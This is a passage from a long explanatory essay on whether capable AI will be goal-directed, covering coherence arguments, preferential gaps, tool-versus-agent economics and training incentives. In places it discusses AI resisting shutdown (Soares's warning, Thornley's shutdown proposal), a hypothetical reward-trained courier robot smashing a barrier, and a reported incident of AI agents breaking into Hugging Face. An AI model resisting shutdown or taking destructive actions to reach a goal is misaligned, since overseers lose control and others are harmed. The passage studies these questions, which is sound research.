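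Arghal and colleagues then looked for the model's internal representation of the grid. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict what was in each square from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. The probe was right for about 70% of squares. On average, it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was less accurate about the walls. Rajcic and Søgaard had earlier trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and none of their probes could identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. The results don't conflict, because Rajcic and Søgaard used fixed weights, while Arghal and colleagues used activity that changes with the grid the model is given.

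For each move that was wrong on the real grid, Arghal and colleagues checked whether it would have been right on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of these moves would have been right, ranging from 37.4% to 88.4% depending on the type of grid. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the world rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is promising, but with only four possible moves, some of the matches must be due to chance. In most types of grid, the model's moves also fitted the real map better than the decoded one. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of moves were optimal on the real map and 90.1% on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced a blurred picture to a single position each for the model and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps fitted better than the real one, but allowing more positions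 also makes it easier for any move to count as optimal.

It is also unclear whether the decoded map guides the model's moves. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with its activity on a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing activity in a single layer, at the positions where the probe had read the map, didn't change the moves. The moves changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it gives its move.

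## Whether coherence arguments push agents towards goals

Tests like these describe a system at one time, and the system may change later. Grace argues that pressure to be coherent will tend to make agents more goal-directed. She agrees with Shah that a coherent agent could do anything, including lie on the ground and twitch. But she objects that he asks what coherence logically implies, when the kinds of behaviour it makes likely matter more.

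Probability doesn't help if "coherent" means only that an agent maximises some utility function over histories, since every agent does that. Grace therefore uses a stricter standard, under which an agent is coherent only if its behaviour makes sense given the preferences and beliefs it actually has. An observer can always invent a utility function that fits what an agent does, but the agent may not have that utility function.

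### Coherence as a pressure

One of Grace's examples is a bot that manages your gym membership. It signs you up for \$5 a week, upgrades you to \$7 for the same membership plus morning classes, and then accepts a \$1 discount that limits you to evenings. You now pay \$6 a week for less than you got for \$5. If the bot just likes agreeing to things, it has done nothing wrong by its own standards. But if it wants you to have a good membership and to keep your money, and weighs these wishes differently in different comparisons, then it is wasting \$52 a year that it would rather you kept, and it has a reason to change.

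She also imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both couples are behaving identically, but we would expect only the second to drive off once they settle their disagreement.

Grace describes three ways the pressure could act. The agent may reform its own preferences. Its designers, or a selection process that favours success, may make it more coherent. Or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. She focuses on self-reform and expects the others to be similar, though she says she hasn't thought them through.

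An AI's designers, unlike the AI itself, can have a reason to change preferences that are perfectly coherent. Suppose an AI will pay \$15 for a red ball on Tuesdays but only \$10 on other days. Its preferences are odd but consistent, so it has no reason of its own to change them. But if you turn down a red ball at \$13 and your AI then buys one for \$15 because it's Tuesday, the two of you together have done worse than you could have, so you have a reason to retrain it.

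### Where reform leads

Grace's argument from coherence to goals also requires reform to favour some kinds of behaviour over others. She imagines a creature that is indifferent to trading a red ball for anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones. Someone could repeatedly buy a red ball from it for ten blue balls and sell it back for fifteen, and the creature would lose five blue balls each time. Grace thinks the creature is much more likely to fix this by valuing a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones than by developing a passion for riding dolphins or for a particular sequence of trades.

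So a reformed agent will probably resemble its old self, with less conflict and less waste. Waste makes an agent less effective, as when a company keeps rotating between three chief executives with different plans. Grace hypothesises that agents generally become more goal-directed as they become more coherent, and that reform will rarely turn one into something like the twitching robot. She finds both hypotheses initially plausible, and AI Impacts also treats them as plausible. She doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Humans still choose inconsistently in Allais's puzzle after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, though computers have sometimes managed quickly what took evolution much longer.

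The hypotheses also depend on what the agent cared about to begin with. A muddled collector of red balls will become an efficient one as it becomes more coherent. But if someone keeps her promises only when she is in the mood, becoming more coherent might make her keep them reliably, which gives her no general reason to gather resources. Grace expects AI systems to start out caring about things like money, points and clicks. If they do, coherence will make them better at getting those things, but they will have started out caring about them because of how people build them.

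### Whether an incoherent agent has reason to reform

In a footnote, Grace doubts whether a genuinely incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards. For example, the fruit trader prefers a quince and 99 cents to an apple and a dollar, a pear and 98 cents to the quince and 99 cents, and an apple and 97 cents to the pear and 98 cents. If we chain these preferences together, she is better off after losing three cents. To say that the trades harmed her, we have to put her preference for more money ahead of three other preferences that she may hold just as firmly. And if she does decide to reform, she can break the cycle by dropping any one of her preferences between fruits, but her preferences don't determine which one she should drop.

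An agent that evaluates things incoherently could justify becoming more coherent, but it could justify becoming less coherent in the same way, much as anything follows from a contradiction in logic.

People don't seem to reason like this. Someone with slightly inconsistent preferences doesn't usually conclude that losing money is good for her, and people seem to become more coherent over time. Grace guesses that incoherent creatures often want to reform, which is enough for her argument. But to apply the argument to unfamiliar machines, we would have to know what makes people reform and whether the machines share it.

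### Having goals weakly or strongly

Shah replied that Grace had misunderstood which view he was attacking. He thinks the coherence arguments work if we assume that an agent cares about things, and that those things are probably fairly simple, but then we have already assumed goal-directedness. He denies only that principles of rationality can show that an agent must care about things because it is superintelligent.

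Grace then suggested distinguishing agents that have goals weakly from agents that have them strongly. An agent that twitches because of flickering, conflicting urges towards different outcomes has goals weakly, and it may develop into one that systematically pursues some of those outcomes. Shah agreed that coherence arguments could explain that development, but neither claimed to know how strong the effect was. On balance, he expected a superintelligent AI to care about things in the first place, but he thought it would depend on how people built it. He wasn't sure that a superintelligent expert system, which applies rules written by people, would care about things, or that GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, did.

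Part of the misunderstanding came from the word "imply", which in ordinary speech can mean "make likely". Grace suggested that Shah change his title. Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, proposed "entail", and the essay is now called *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*.

Ngo instead worries that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to be a coherent expected utility maximiser. Grace's standard requires preferences that exist inside an agent, separately from its behaviour. But she suggests that a preference is something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. That again describes behaviour, so Ngo thinks Shah's objection still applies. He says he doesn't understand the claim that agents with weak goals have reason to become expected utility maximisers, and he doubts that anyone else does, but he doesn't say it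 is false.

He compares utility to health points in a computer game. A character dies when its health points reach zero, and we could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always good. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points or that the theorems apply to them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, was happy to accept the comparison. He thought it would be a great advance if someone proved that doctors triaging emergency patients would do best by assigning health points, even if the proof took the notion of damage for granted. Ngo agreed that this might help doctors set priorities, but he wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by maximising its health points, because the concept isn't well defined for cells and tissues. He thinks people make the same mistake when they use utility functions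 to reason about how to design AI.

Adam Shimi, who has worked on defining goal-directedness, hoped to answer Ngo by allowing only utility functions that fit what we know about how agents think. Ngo replied that symbolic AI, the attempt to build intelligence from explicit rules and symbols, had failed badly at matching internal concepts with mathematical formalisms. He admitted the analogy was loose.

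Grace's gym bot is a convincing example partly because she specifies its preferences. With a trained neural network, we would have to work out which patterns in its behaviour reflected preferences before we could ask whether those preferences conflicted. Her argument therefore describes a plausible tendency in agents that have preferences, but doesn't give us a way to tell which systems have them.

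### Preferences with gaps

Another commenter noted that a creature repeatedly exploited by one kind of money pump might adopt a simple fix for that pump instead of making its preferences coherent. The philosopher Elliott Thornley described a much more general fix in 2023.

Part of his argument was that there are no coherence theorems, meaning that no theorem shows that an agent is liable to pursue *dominated* strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if an alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. An example is paying three cents to get your own apple back.

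The VNM theorem shows that preferences satisfying four axioms can be represented by a utility function, and has nothing to do with dominated strategies. The same is true of the statistician Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of assuming them. Dutch book arguments show that someone with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money, but they don't constrain her preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to linking dominated strategies with expected utility. It shows that certain policies are undominated exactly when they maximise expected utility for some assignment of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

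The remaining arguments are money pumps, which rely on further assumptions about the agent. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a money pump for each of the four VNM axioms. His pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so his case for all four axioms depends on whether his argument for completeness works.

An agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it has to do something when faced with two options. There are two ways to have no preference. Suppose you don't mind which of two pots you get, because each contains ten dollar bills. If I add a dollar to one, you will want that one, so your original attitude was indifference. But if you are choosing between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, you may prefer neither, and still prefer neither when I add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this kind of incompleteness a *preferential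 gap*.

Let $A$ be the egg with a dollar, $A^-$ the egg alone, and $B$ the album. You prefer $A$ to $A^-$, but have no preference between $B$ and either of them. No utility function over these three outcomes can represent this. It would have to satisfy

$$u(A) > u(A^-), \qquad u(B) = u(A), \qquad u(B) = u(A^-),$$

which is impossible.

These preferences seem to expose you to a money pump. You hold $A$, and I offer you $B$ for it. You have no preference between them, so you might accept. Then I offer you $A^-$ for $B$, and you might accept that too. You end up with only the egg, when you could have kept the egg and the dollar.

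However, your preferences don't require you to accept both offers. Thornley suggests the rule "never choose an option that is worse than one you have turned down". Once you have turned down $A$, the rule forbids $A^-$, so you keep the album and have lost nothing by your own standards.

Thornley proves that the rule never makes you act against your strict preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive, you know what offers are coming, and you can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose you turned down $A$, and your options are now $A^-$ and $C$. The rule makes you choose $C$, which would go against your preferences only if $C$ were worse than $A^-$. But then both options would be worse than $A$, so you would have foreseen this and kept $A$.

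If we know that the agent cares only about what it ends up with, we can detect a gap in its preferences from its behaviour. Suppose it chooses $A$ over $B$, later trades $A$ for $B$, and then refuses to trade $B$ for $A$ plus a dollar. It can't have been indifferent between $A$ and $B$, because it would then have accepted the last trade. But if we know nothing about its preferences, Shah's construction still applies, and some utility function over histories fits everything it did. Thornley's argument therefore concerns representation by a utility function over the outcomes the agent cares about.

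### Replies to Thornley

Some critics objected to calling this the absence of coherence theorems. One compared it to claiming that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because we can dispute the assumptions behind the most famous one.

Shah gave what he called a fairly boring example of a coherence theorem. Let $m(x,y)$ be the amount an agent would pay to move from world $x$ to world $y$, and suppose it never pays a positive total to go round a loop. If $m(x,y)$ and $m(y,z)$ are both positive, $m(z,x)$ must be negative, since otherwise the agent would pay a positive total to go from $x$ to $y$ to $z$ and back to $x$.

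Thornley accepted that Shah had a theorem, but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. An agent with gaps in its preferences needn't have any cycles, and it may not have the single price for each move that Shah's theorem assumes. Thornley didn't mind what anyone called a coherence theorem, as long as they stopped claiming that theorems show that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Shah thought the point about completeness was much the same as his earlier point that coherence arguments don't show that an agent must have preferences.

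Gustafsson argues that whether a choice is rational depends only on what is still available. When you hold the album and I offer you the egg alone, you no longer have the option of the egg with a dollar, so you have no reason to refuse. Thornley was willing to grant this for the sake of argument, because he was asking what advanced AI will do rather than what it rationally ought to do. Many people let their past choices affect their later ones, and a machine could be much better at remembering what it has turned down. Thornley's reply seems right as a defence of a prediction, since a programmer could build such a machine even if it might be irrational by Gustafsson's principle.

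Others defended gaps on practical grounds. Comparing everything with everything takes time and computing power, and an agent that fills its gaps carelessly can make matters worse. Suppose an agent prefers $A$ to $A^-$ and fills its gaps by preferring $B$ to $A$ and $A^-$ to $B$. Its preferences are now complete, but they form a cycle, which exposes it to a money pump that the gaps had prevented.

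Another critic questioned the assumption that agents know what offers are coming. Suppose you have turned down an egg and an album at different times, and can now choose only between a slightly worse egg and a slightly worse album. Either choice breaks Thornley's rule. Thornley would blame your ignorance for this, and an agent with complete preferences can also regret rejecting an offer when nothing as good comes along. But the critic also thought the rule was an awkward imitation of consistent preferences, and expected training to produce more explicit and coherent ones. A similar reply was that for any capable agent with gaps in its preferences, there could be an equally capable one with complete preferences, which would often be simpler. That may be true, but we would also need evidence that training tends to produce the simpler one.

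### Gaps and the off switch

Thornley proposes using preferential gaps to make AIs less likely to resist shutdown. Roughly, an AI with a gap between being shut down and staying in operation may have no reason to give anything up to prevent shutdown. The proposal would be much less attractive if agents with gaps kept harming themselves. John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI safety researchers, argued that such agents play strictly dominated strategies, but Petersen set out theorems against this claim in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023).

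Whether the agent avoids such losses depends on the rule it follows. Wentworth had earlier described an agent that trades only when it prefers what it is offered. This agent never gives up $A$ for $B$, so it avoids the first trap. But suppose it starts with the egg alone, and I offer it the album for the egg, and then the egg and a dollar for the album. It refuses the first trade and never reaches the second, so it ends up a dollar worse off than it could have been. It could avoid this by comparing whole plans. Keeping the egg is worse than taking the album and then swapping it for the egg and a dollar, so the agent can reject the plan of keeping the egg at the outset.

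Following a rule like Thornley's can still gradually close the gaps. Suppose you have no preference between the album and any of 21 versions of the egg, which come with \$0 to \$20 in whole dollars. If you turn down the egg with \$15 to keep the album, you must then refuse the egg with anything less. You can still choose six of the versions, but you act as if you preferred the album to the other fifteen. People who work on the shutdown problem call this *trammelling*, and it could eventually leave the AI acting as if it had a preference about being shut down. Thornley concedes that his agent would eventually act as if its preferences were complete, but only after turning down a wide enough range of options. That might take a very long time, or never happen.

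In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic argued that Petersen's proposal makes all the trammelling happen at the first step instead of avoiding it. If so, preferential gaps might not serve Thornley's purpose, though Petersen may still be right that agents with such gaps needn't play dominated strategies.

Chance also creates a puzzle for agents with gaps in their preferences. I toss a coin to decide which of two boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, then add a dollar to the left box. Each box has a 50% chance of containing the egg and a 50% chance of containing the album, but the left one also contains a dollar, so it looks better. Yet however the coin landed, you have no preference between what the two boxes actually contain. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), by Gustafsson and Tomi Francis, argues that you should prefer the left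 box. If that is right, rationality constrains agents with gaps more than we might have thought. But you could follow this advice and still have a gap between the egg and the album.

### Who would exploit a superintelligence?

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines the argument from exploitation to predictions about AI. According to a summary by Harris, the argument relies on three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise expected utility. Bales argues that all three are false, and that we can learn something about how to model advanced AI from how the argument fails.

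Thornley's agent is a counterexample to the second claim. The indicator utility function is a problem for the third, because it fits any behaviour.

A money pump usually needs somebody to operate it. One commenter on Thornley's argument asked who would be able to exploit a superintelligence. Traders in financial markets might try, but an AI could learn to set consistent prices there without making the rest of its preferences consistent. To make itself unexploitable, it would also have to give up some of its preferences, and it might consider that worse than an occasional loss. The commenter allowed that an agent with circular preferences could lose money even without an adversary, for example by repeatedly paying for taxis round San Francisco Bay.

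Someone else suggested looking for results about which AI systems succeed and spread, rather than which are rational. A theorem showing that successful systems tend to seek resources would matter for safety even if none exactly satisfied the VNM axioms. It would also be closer to what Grace means by selection and competition.

### Two parts of an argument

The debate resumed in 2026, when Yudkowsky commented on Shah's essay, asking whether the objection was really as bad as it looked to him. His example is again an agent that pays to swap fruit in a circle. He argues that if an AI is trained by reinforcement learning on later outcomes, strategies that go in circles will score lower, and that natural selection likewise disfavours them in animals. He thinks it doesn't matter that an AI could in principle value histories that contain circular trades, because training would "crush out" such preferences.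 He mentions the July 2026 attack in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says agents with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to do it.

Suppose we train the fruit trader by grading her on how much money she has at the end. She scores 100 if she sits still and 97 if she makes one circuit, so training will favour sitting still, however much she enjoys the circuit for its own sake. This is the pressure from designers that Grace described. Like the owner who objects to paying more on Tuesdays, it can remove coherent preferences, which makes it a better answer to Shah's construction than any money pump.

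Still, this is a claim about what a certain kind of training tends to do, and that training affects only preferences that lower the grade. If we grade the courier on deliveries alone, and the bridge and the road are equally quick, training doesn't select against a preference for alternating between them.

One reply to Yudkowsky was that the argument for danger needs two parts. We first need a reason to think that outcomes matter to the agent. Then we can argue that if they do, a highly competent agent will seek resources and control. Shah's point was only that we can't leave out the first part. For example, an agent might want to act randomly on impulse and never plan, and it could satisfy this desire perfectly without any power over the world.

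The same commenter thought Yudkowsky's remarks about training could supply the missing part. Developers already use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when an automatic check, such as running its code, shows that it succeeded. The commenter strongly expected powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem rules out the alternatives, and he thought this left an important opportunity for people trying to make AI safe. He also thought Yudkowsky's earlier writing had tended to assume, without argument, that outcomes matter to the agent.

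Another participant said Shah's title was false and had misled many people, though the essay made a valid point if you ignored the title. This participant used "coherence arguments" for a wide range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's argument about training. The defender of the two-part version replied that a prediction about how developers will train AI is a different kind of claim from an argument about consistent preferences. We could define a coherent agent as one that is effective at bringing about future outcomes, but then concluding that coherent agents are goal-directed would be partly circular.

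To show that the assumption about outcomes matters, he imagined a class of high-school pupils running a pretend stock market. They only want prices to hit their favourite numbers, such as 69 and 666, and none of them cares about finishing with a lot of fake money, so the market would be full of easy profits that nobody takes.

The other participant answered that pupils who trade like this will soon run out of money, and traders with coherent strategies will dominate. If one pupil keeps paying \$69 for shares that others will sell at \$60, she loses \$9 on each, and whoever sells to her gains \$9, whether or not he cares about money. Competition can therefore favour coherent trading even if no trader wants to be coherent. But this argument works in the classroom because pupils need money to keep influencing prices. To apply it to AI, we would have to show that AI systems compete for something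 they can't operate without. Competition also changes which traders have influence rather than what any of them wants.

Competition might also take place inside a single agent. *Foom and Doom 2* argues that we should expect a superintelligence to behave like a *pure consequentialist*, caring only about future outcomes, unless somebody invents techniques to prevent it. A critic denied that Yudkowsky had ever claimed this, and thought Yudkowsky might accept that an AI's preferences would be mixed. The critic came closer to accepting the argument about internal competition than any of the other arguments for pure consequentialism.

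A commenter on Shah's essay had suggested something similar years before: if an AI is at least partly goal-directed, that part will tend to remove the rest. Suppose the courier robot wants to deliver parcels, but also has a habit of driving twice round the depot every morning. Wanting to deliver parcels gives it a reason to get rid of the habit, but the habit gives it no reason to change what it wants. Shah thought this seemed right, though he was uneasy about dividing an AI into parts and said a proof would need some assumption about the rest of the AI. For instance, if the courier also refuses to break its promises, and has promised never to alter its own software, the habit may survive.

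## Whether training and demand make capable AI goal-directed

Shah argued for his second claim, that people will probably build goal-directed AI, in a follow-up essay. He discussed five reasons to expect or want goal-directed systems. He found some of them persuasive, but none is a theorem, and he hoped researchers would look for alternatives.

### What people want from AI

People have goals and will pay for machines that help achieve them. Shah points out that this gives people a reason to want the human and the machine *together* to pursue a goal. The machine can do its part without pursuing a goal itself, as a route planner does. But if the machine is much more intelligent than its owner, she will probably do best to leave most decisions to it, and then the machine itself will look goal-directed.

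Shah thinks that even a small human role might make a difference. Suppose a manager tells an AI each morning what to do, and it plans only as far as the evening. It could be extremely useful without having any aims for next year. He doesn't claim that this would be safe, since a powerful planner could do a lot of damage in a day.

Another reason is that goal-directed systems find methods that people haven't thought of. Shah's example is AlphaGo's famous 37th move. He says goal-directed behaviour is one of the few known ways for AI to exceed human performance. He suggests alternatives, such as a system that reasons as a human would but for much longer, or one that is unsure what people want and asks them when its options differ greatly.

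He gives less weight to the fact that the only generally intelligent agents we know, humans and perhaps some animals such as octopuses, are goal-directed. The sample is one species, or at most a few, and evolution produced them all. He is also unimpressed by the argument that goals make a machine predictable. If he played chess against Magnus Carlsen, he could predict that Carlsen would win, but not which moves Carlsen would make. And if goal-directed machines tend to cause catastrophes, being able to predict that outcome is not a good reason to build one.

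The essayist Gwern makes a stronger economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A "tool AI" only provides information, and people decide what to do with it. An "agent AI" acts by itself. Gwern argues that people who have to approve every action will slow the machine down. Suppose the human's part takes up a fraction $h$ of the total time, and the machine's part becomes $s$ times faster. The whole process then becomes

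$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

times faster. If $h$ is one half, the process can never go more than twice as fast, however fast the machine gets. In high-frequency trading, a firm that accepted such a delay would be at a crippling disadvantage. The better the machine becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the human, even if the machine is worse than the human in some other ways.

Human supervision can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with help from chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used a program to check for blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked from moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, wins increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

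*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because their users want it.

However, a customer who wants a machine that acts doesn't necessarily want one with long-term goals. A trader needs software that buys and sells in microseconds, but she doesn't need it to have a preference about whether it will still be running next year. Gwern's economic argument is mainly about removing human approval, and a system can act without approval while having no goals beyond its current task. The argument supports Shah's claim better when the task itself is long, because a company that wants a machine to run a factory for a year wants one that will keep working towards the year's results.

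### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern also argues that agents will be better than tools at learning and reasoning. An agent can do everything a tool can, since it can choose to only answer questions. So the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is worthwhile.

He also gives examples of actions that improve inference. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs far fewer patients than a trial of fixed size. A neural network that can choose which parts of a picture to examine closely may recognise more than a network that treats every part alike. A system can learn faster if it chooses which examples to study.

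These are actions in a very broad sense. A network that chooses which part of a photograph to examine needn't have any preference about the world outside the photograph. Even if good reasoning involves many such choices, it doesn't follow that a good reasoner will want money or resist shutdown. Gwern replies that no sharp boundary separates an algorithm from its environment. Choosing what to look at in a picture leads to choosing which database to search and what new data to collect, and the more of this a system controls, the more it can do. That seems right, but how far the useful actions extend into the environment will vary from task to task.

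One critic replied that tools and agents will specialise. He agreed that people would build useful agents, but expected most of the intelligence to come from models that learn to predict fixed data. He said that this kind of training used 99.9% of the computing power that went into GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, and that the resulting predictive tool needed only a light adapter to become a chatbot. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning. Even for GPT-3.5, the figure reflects where the model's knowledge came from, not how the finished system behaves. A similarly light adapter might also turn the predictor into an agent.

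### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the Bit Universe paper, wrote *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) in response to people who said that language models had turned out not to want much. He noted that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and claimed that not wanting much and being bad at long tasks were more or less the same fact.

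He uses "want" in what he calls the behaviourist sense. An AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many different obstacles. It doesn't have to feel desire. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out the oranges we had put in it, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

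Long projects run into surprises, so a machine can finish one only if it keeps finding ways around problems and returning to the same target, rather than pursuing something different after each setback. Soares calls this "wanting", and he says it seems almost tautological to him that long projects require it.

He adds, while admitting that he argues for this even less, that the machine's target may differ from the one it was trained on. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, but they came to want good meals, warm nights and the admiration of their friends, and eventually invented birth control. He warns that a machine that is good at overcoming obstacles but has the wrong target will treat our attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

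Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that the argument relies on two meanings of "want". A system that is good at answering "Which action would lead to the most X?" may be just as good at answering the same question about Y. If so, we can change what it pursues by changing the question. Soares's definition might count this as wanting X and then wanting Y, but the usual arguments that AI is dangerous concern a machine whose wants we can't control.

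Soares had earlier argued against relying on a machine that only answers questions, because the world is too complicated for anyone to get a complete plan in advance. Even in chess, nobody could write down a reply to every possible sequence of moves, so the program has to keep running as the game goes on. A planner likewise has to stay involved throughout a long project.

Critics answered that people could ask the planner again at each step. One of them imagined a six-month project in which a human rates how promising each hour of the AI's work looks. The project might succeed even though the AI aims only for a good rating for the current hour. Something similar happens in companies, where a manager with long-term plans directs employees who think only about this week. The critic acknowledged that training on the final result might work much better, but thought this was unclear.

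A defender of Soares replied that wanting comes in degrees, and that an AI that wants whatever its prompt tells it to still wants something. On this view, whether people can see and control its wants is a separate question. This distinction is sensible, but it means that success at long tasks shows only that the whole system pursues a target, not that the model inside it has its own. A reviewer of the essay added that an AI could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and might act on the second want when the two conflict.

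### What different kinds of training reward

Whether an AI ends up wanting long-term results depends partly on what its training rewards. Suppose the courier robot has a third option, which is to take the bridge and smash through the barrier if it's closed. As before, a delivery scores 10 at noon, 7 in the evening and 0 the next day, and the bridge is open with probability 0.8.

| Option | Average delivery score | How often past couriers chose it | Dispatcher's rating |
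|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 8 | 30% | 6 |
| Road | 7 | 70% | 7 |
| Bridge, smashing the barrier if necessary | 10 | never | 0 |

The dispatcher gives the bridge a 6 because she thinks it is open only 60% of the time.

If we train the robot on delivery scores, it will learn to smash the barrier. If we train it to predict what past couriers did and let it act on its predictions, it will take the bridge 30% of the time and the road otherwise, for an average score of $0.3 \times 8 + 0.7 \times 7 = 7.3$. If we train it on the dispatcher's ratings, it will always take the road and score 7. Training on delivery scores gives the highest score, but it is the only one of the three methods that leads the robot to smash the barrier.

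Training on results rewards a state of the world, the parcel on the doorstep by noon, and gives the same credit to every history that leads there. The other two methods reward a feature of the history, either how closely each choice resembles what people did or whether the dispatcher approves of it. Training on results could also take the history into account if we subtracted points for broken barriers, but we would have to think of this in advance and be able to detect them. The dispatcher may also approve of an action because she expects good results. But her ratings give the robot no credit for results she doesn't foresee, so it has less to gain from plans that would surprise her.

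Christiano proposed an approval-based AI that would estimate how highly a person called Hugh would rate each action if he thought about it for a long time, and then take the action with the highest estimate. Dai worried that a search for the highest rating could find strange actions that Hugh's judgement, or the AI's estimate of it, gets badly wrong. An AI that imitates Hugh is less likely to take such actions, because Hugh probably wouldn't have thought of them. Shah replied that if Hugh's judgement is unsafe, his behaviour may be unsafe too, and an imitator would copy it. Both dangers are real, but the one Dai described grows with the number of actions the AI can consider. If one option in a million would fool the dispatcher, a robot that compares only three probably won't find it.

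Dai also doubted that imitation avoids goals. To predict what a goal-directed person would do in an unfamiliar situation, it seems an imitator must do the same kind of planning. Shah had in mind an assistant that pursues X because you do, and switches to Y when you do. This seems less goal-directed than an assistant that pursues X for its own sake. Another commenter pointed out that Shah's assistant would have to keep learning from you. A network trained only once, on someone pursuing X, would probably keep pursuing X after that person had stopped. Shah agreed.

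When he wrote the essay, Shah doubted that reinforcement learning would be enough to produce AI with long-term goals. The agents of the time mostly repeated behaviour that had worked before, and they coped badly with situations unlike those in their training. They also learned from complete attempts at a task, so training an AI to be a chief executive this way would mean letting it run a company many times and grading the results. Shah expected developers to need some other method, which might not give the AI goals.

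He later came to think that deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn from reward, had a better chance of producing general AI by itself than he had thought, and so that powerful AI was more likely to be goal-directed. He thought it likely, though not beyond reasonable doubt, that the method would lead to strongly goal-directed systems. Some doubt remains because training the courier robot on delivery scores, for example, might give it a lasting desire for prompt deliveries, or just a habit of smashing barriers that look like the ones it met in training.

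### Values that depend on the situation

*Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023) argues that AI safety researchers have spent too much time on agents with a single permanent goal. The essay calls an agent strongly coherent if it always chooses roughly the action that maximises the expected value of one fixed utility function over states. Humans and other animals don't behave this way, and the essay suggests that AI systems produced by deep learning probably won't either.

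The alternative comes from *shard theory*, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope. It holds that learning produces many separate values, and that each influences an agent's decisions most in situations like those in which training reinforced it. If training rewarded speed on motorways and care near schools, the courier might hurry on motorways and slow down near schools without having any fixed rate for trading time against risk.

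The main evidence comes from animals. Fear, play, friendship and love helped our ancestors to survive and have descendants, but people and other mammals seem to value these things for themselves. Natural selection for one result produced many values that used to promote it. The essay presents this argument as low-confidence speculation. Its sequel adds that agents with values like these wouldn't choose to become strongly coherent. Most of us would refuse a pill that made us maximise one simple function, because it would destroy most of what we care about.

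One reply was that an agent can remain goal-directed without taking the pill. It can resolve the conflicts it notices among its values without replacing them all with a single utility function. This is close to what Grace expects from reform. The reply also implies that an agent could be dangerous without being strongly coherent, since an agent with several values can still pursue one of them ruthlessly.

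Another reply was that agents with varied values might build a maximiser even if they would never become one. For example, they could put a capable AI inside a program that repeatedly asks it for plans and carries out whichever scores highest. The author answered that nobody knows how to design a sophisticated mind directly, and that people can only search for one by training, which produces varied values. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because the program could use a mind that training had already produced.

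A third commenter thought the kind of training mattered. A model trained to predict text has to predict the next word well in an enormous range of contexts, which leaves little room for a narrow goal. Reinforcement learning rewards fewer things and gives the model more freedom in how it achieves them. The commenter therefore expected reinforcement learning to produce narrower aims, which would make models more coherent in one sense but wouldn't necessarily stop their behaviour in one context from undermining what they do in another.

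Someone defending the essay cited a 2023 survey in which experts judged the intelligence and coherence of animals, people, organisations and machines. The experts tended to rate the more intelligent ones as less coherent, with a single ant at one extreme and humans at the other. A critic wondered what they had been measuring. The survey's author had suggested that future work might measure an animal's coherence by how much of its effort goes into survival, and a machine's by how well it copes with changes in its environment. Humans would do badly by the first standard and very well by the second. A painter looks incoherent if we assume that her goal is survival, but painting may be exactly what she wants to do.

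### Preferences that language models report

"Contra 'Strong Coherence'" asked for evidence of systems that become more coherent as they get larger. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) claim to have found such evidence in language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and required each model to answer "A" or "B" for the implied state of the world it would prefer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

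To see whether the answers fitted a utility function, they assumed that the utility of each outcome $x$ varies randomly around a mean $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$. The model should then choose $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the means differ by 1 and both variances are ½, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. The better this formula fits all the answers, the more they look like a single ranking with some noise.

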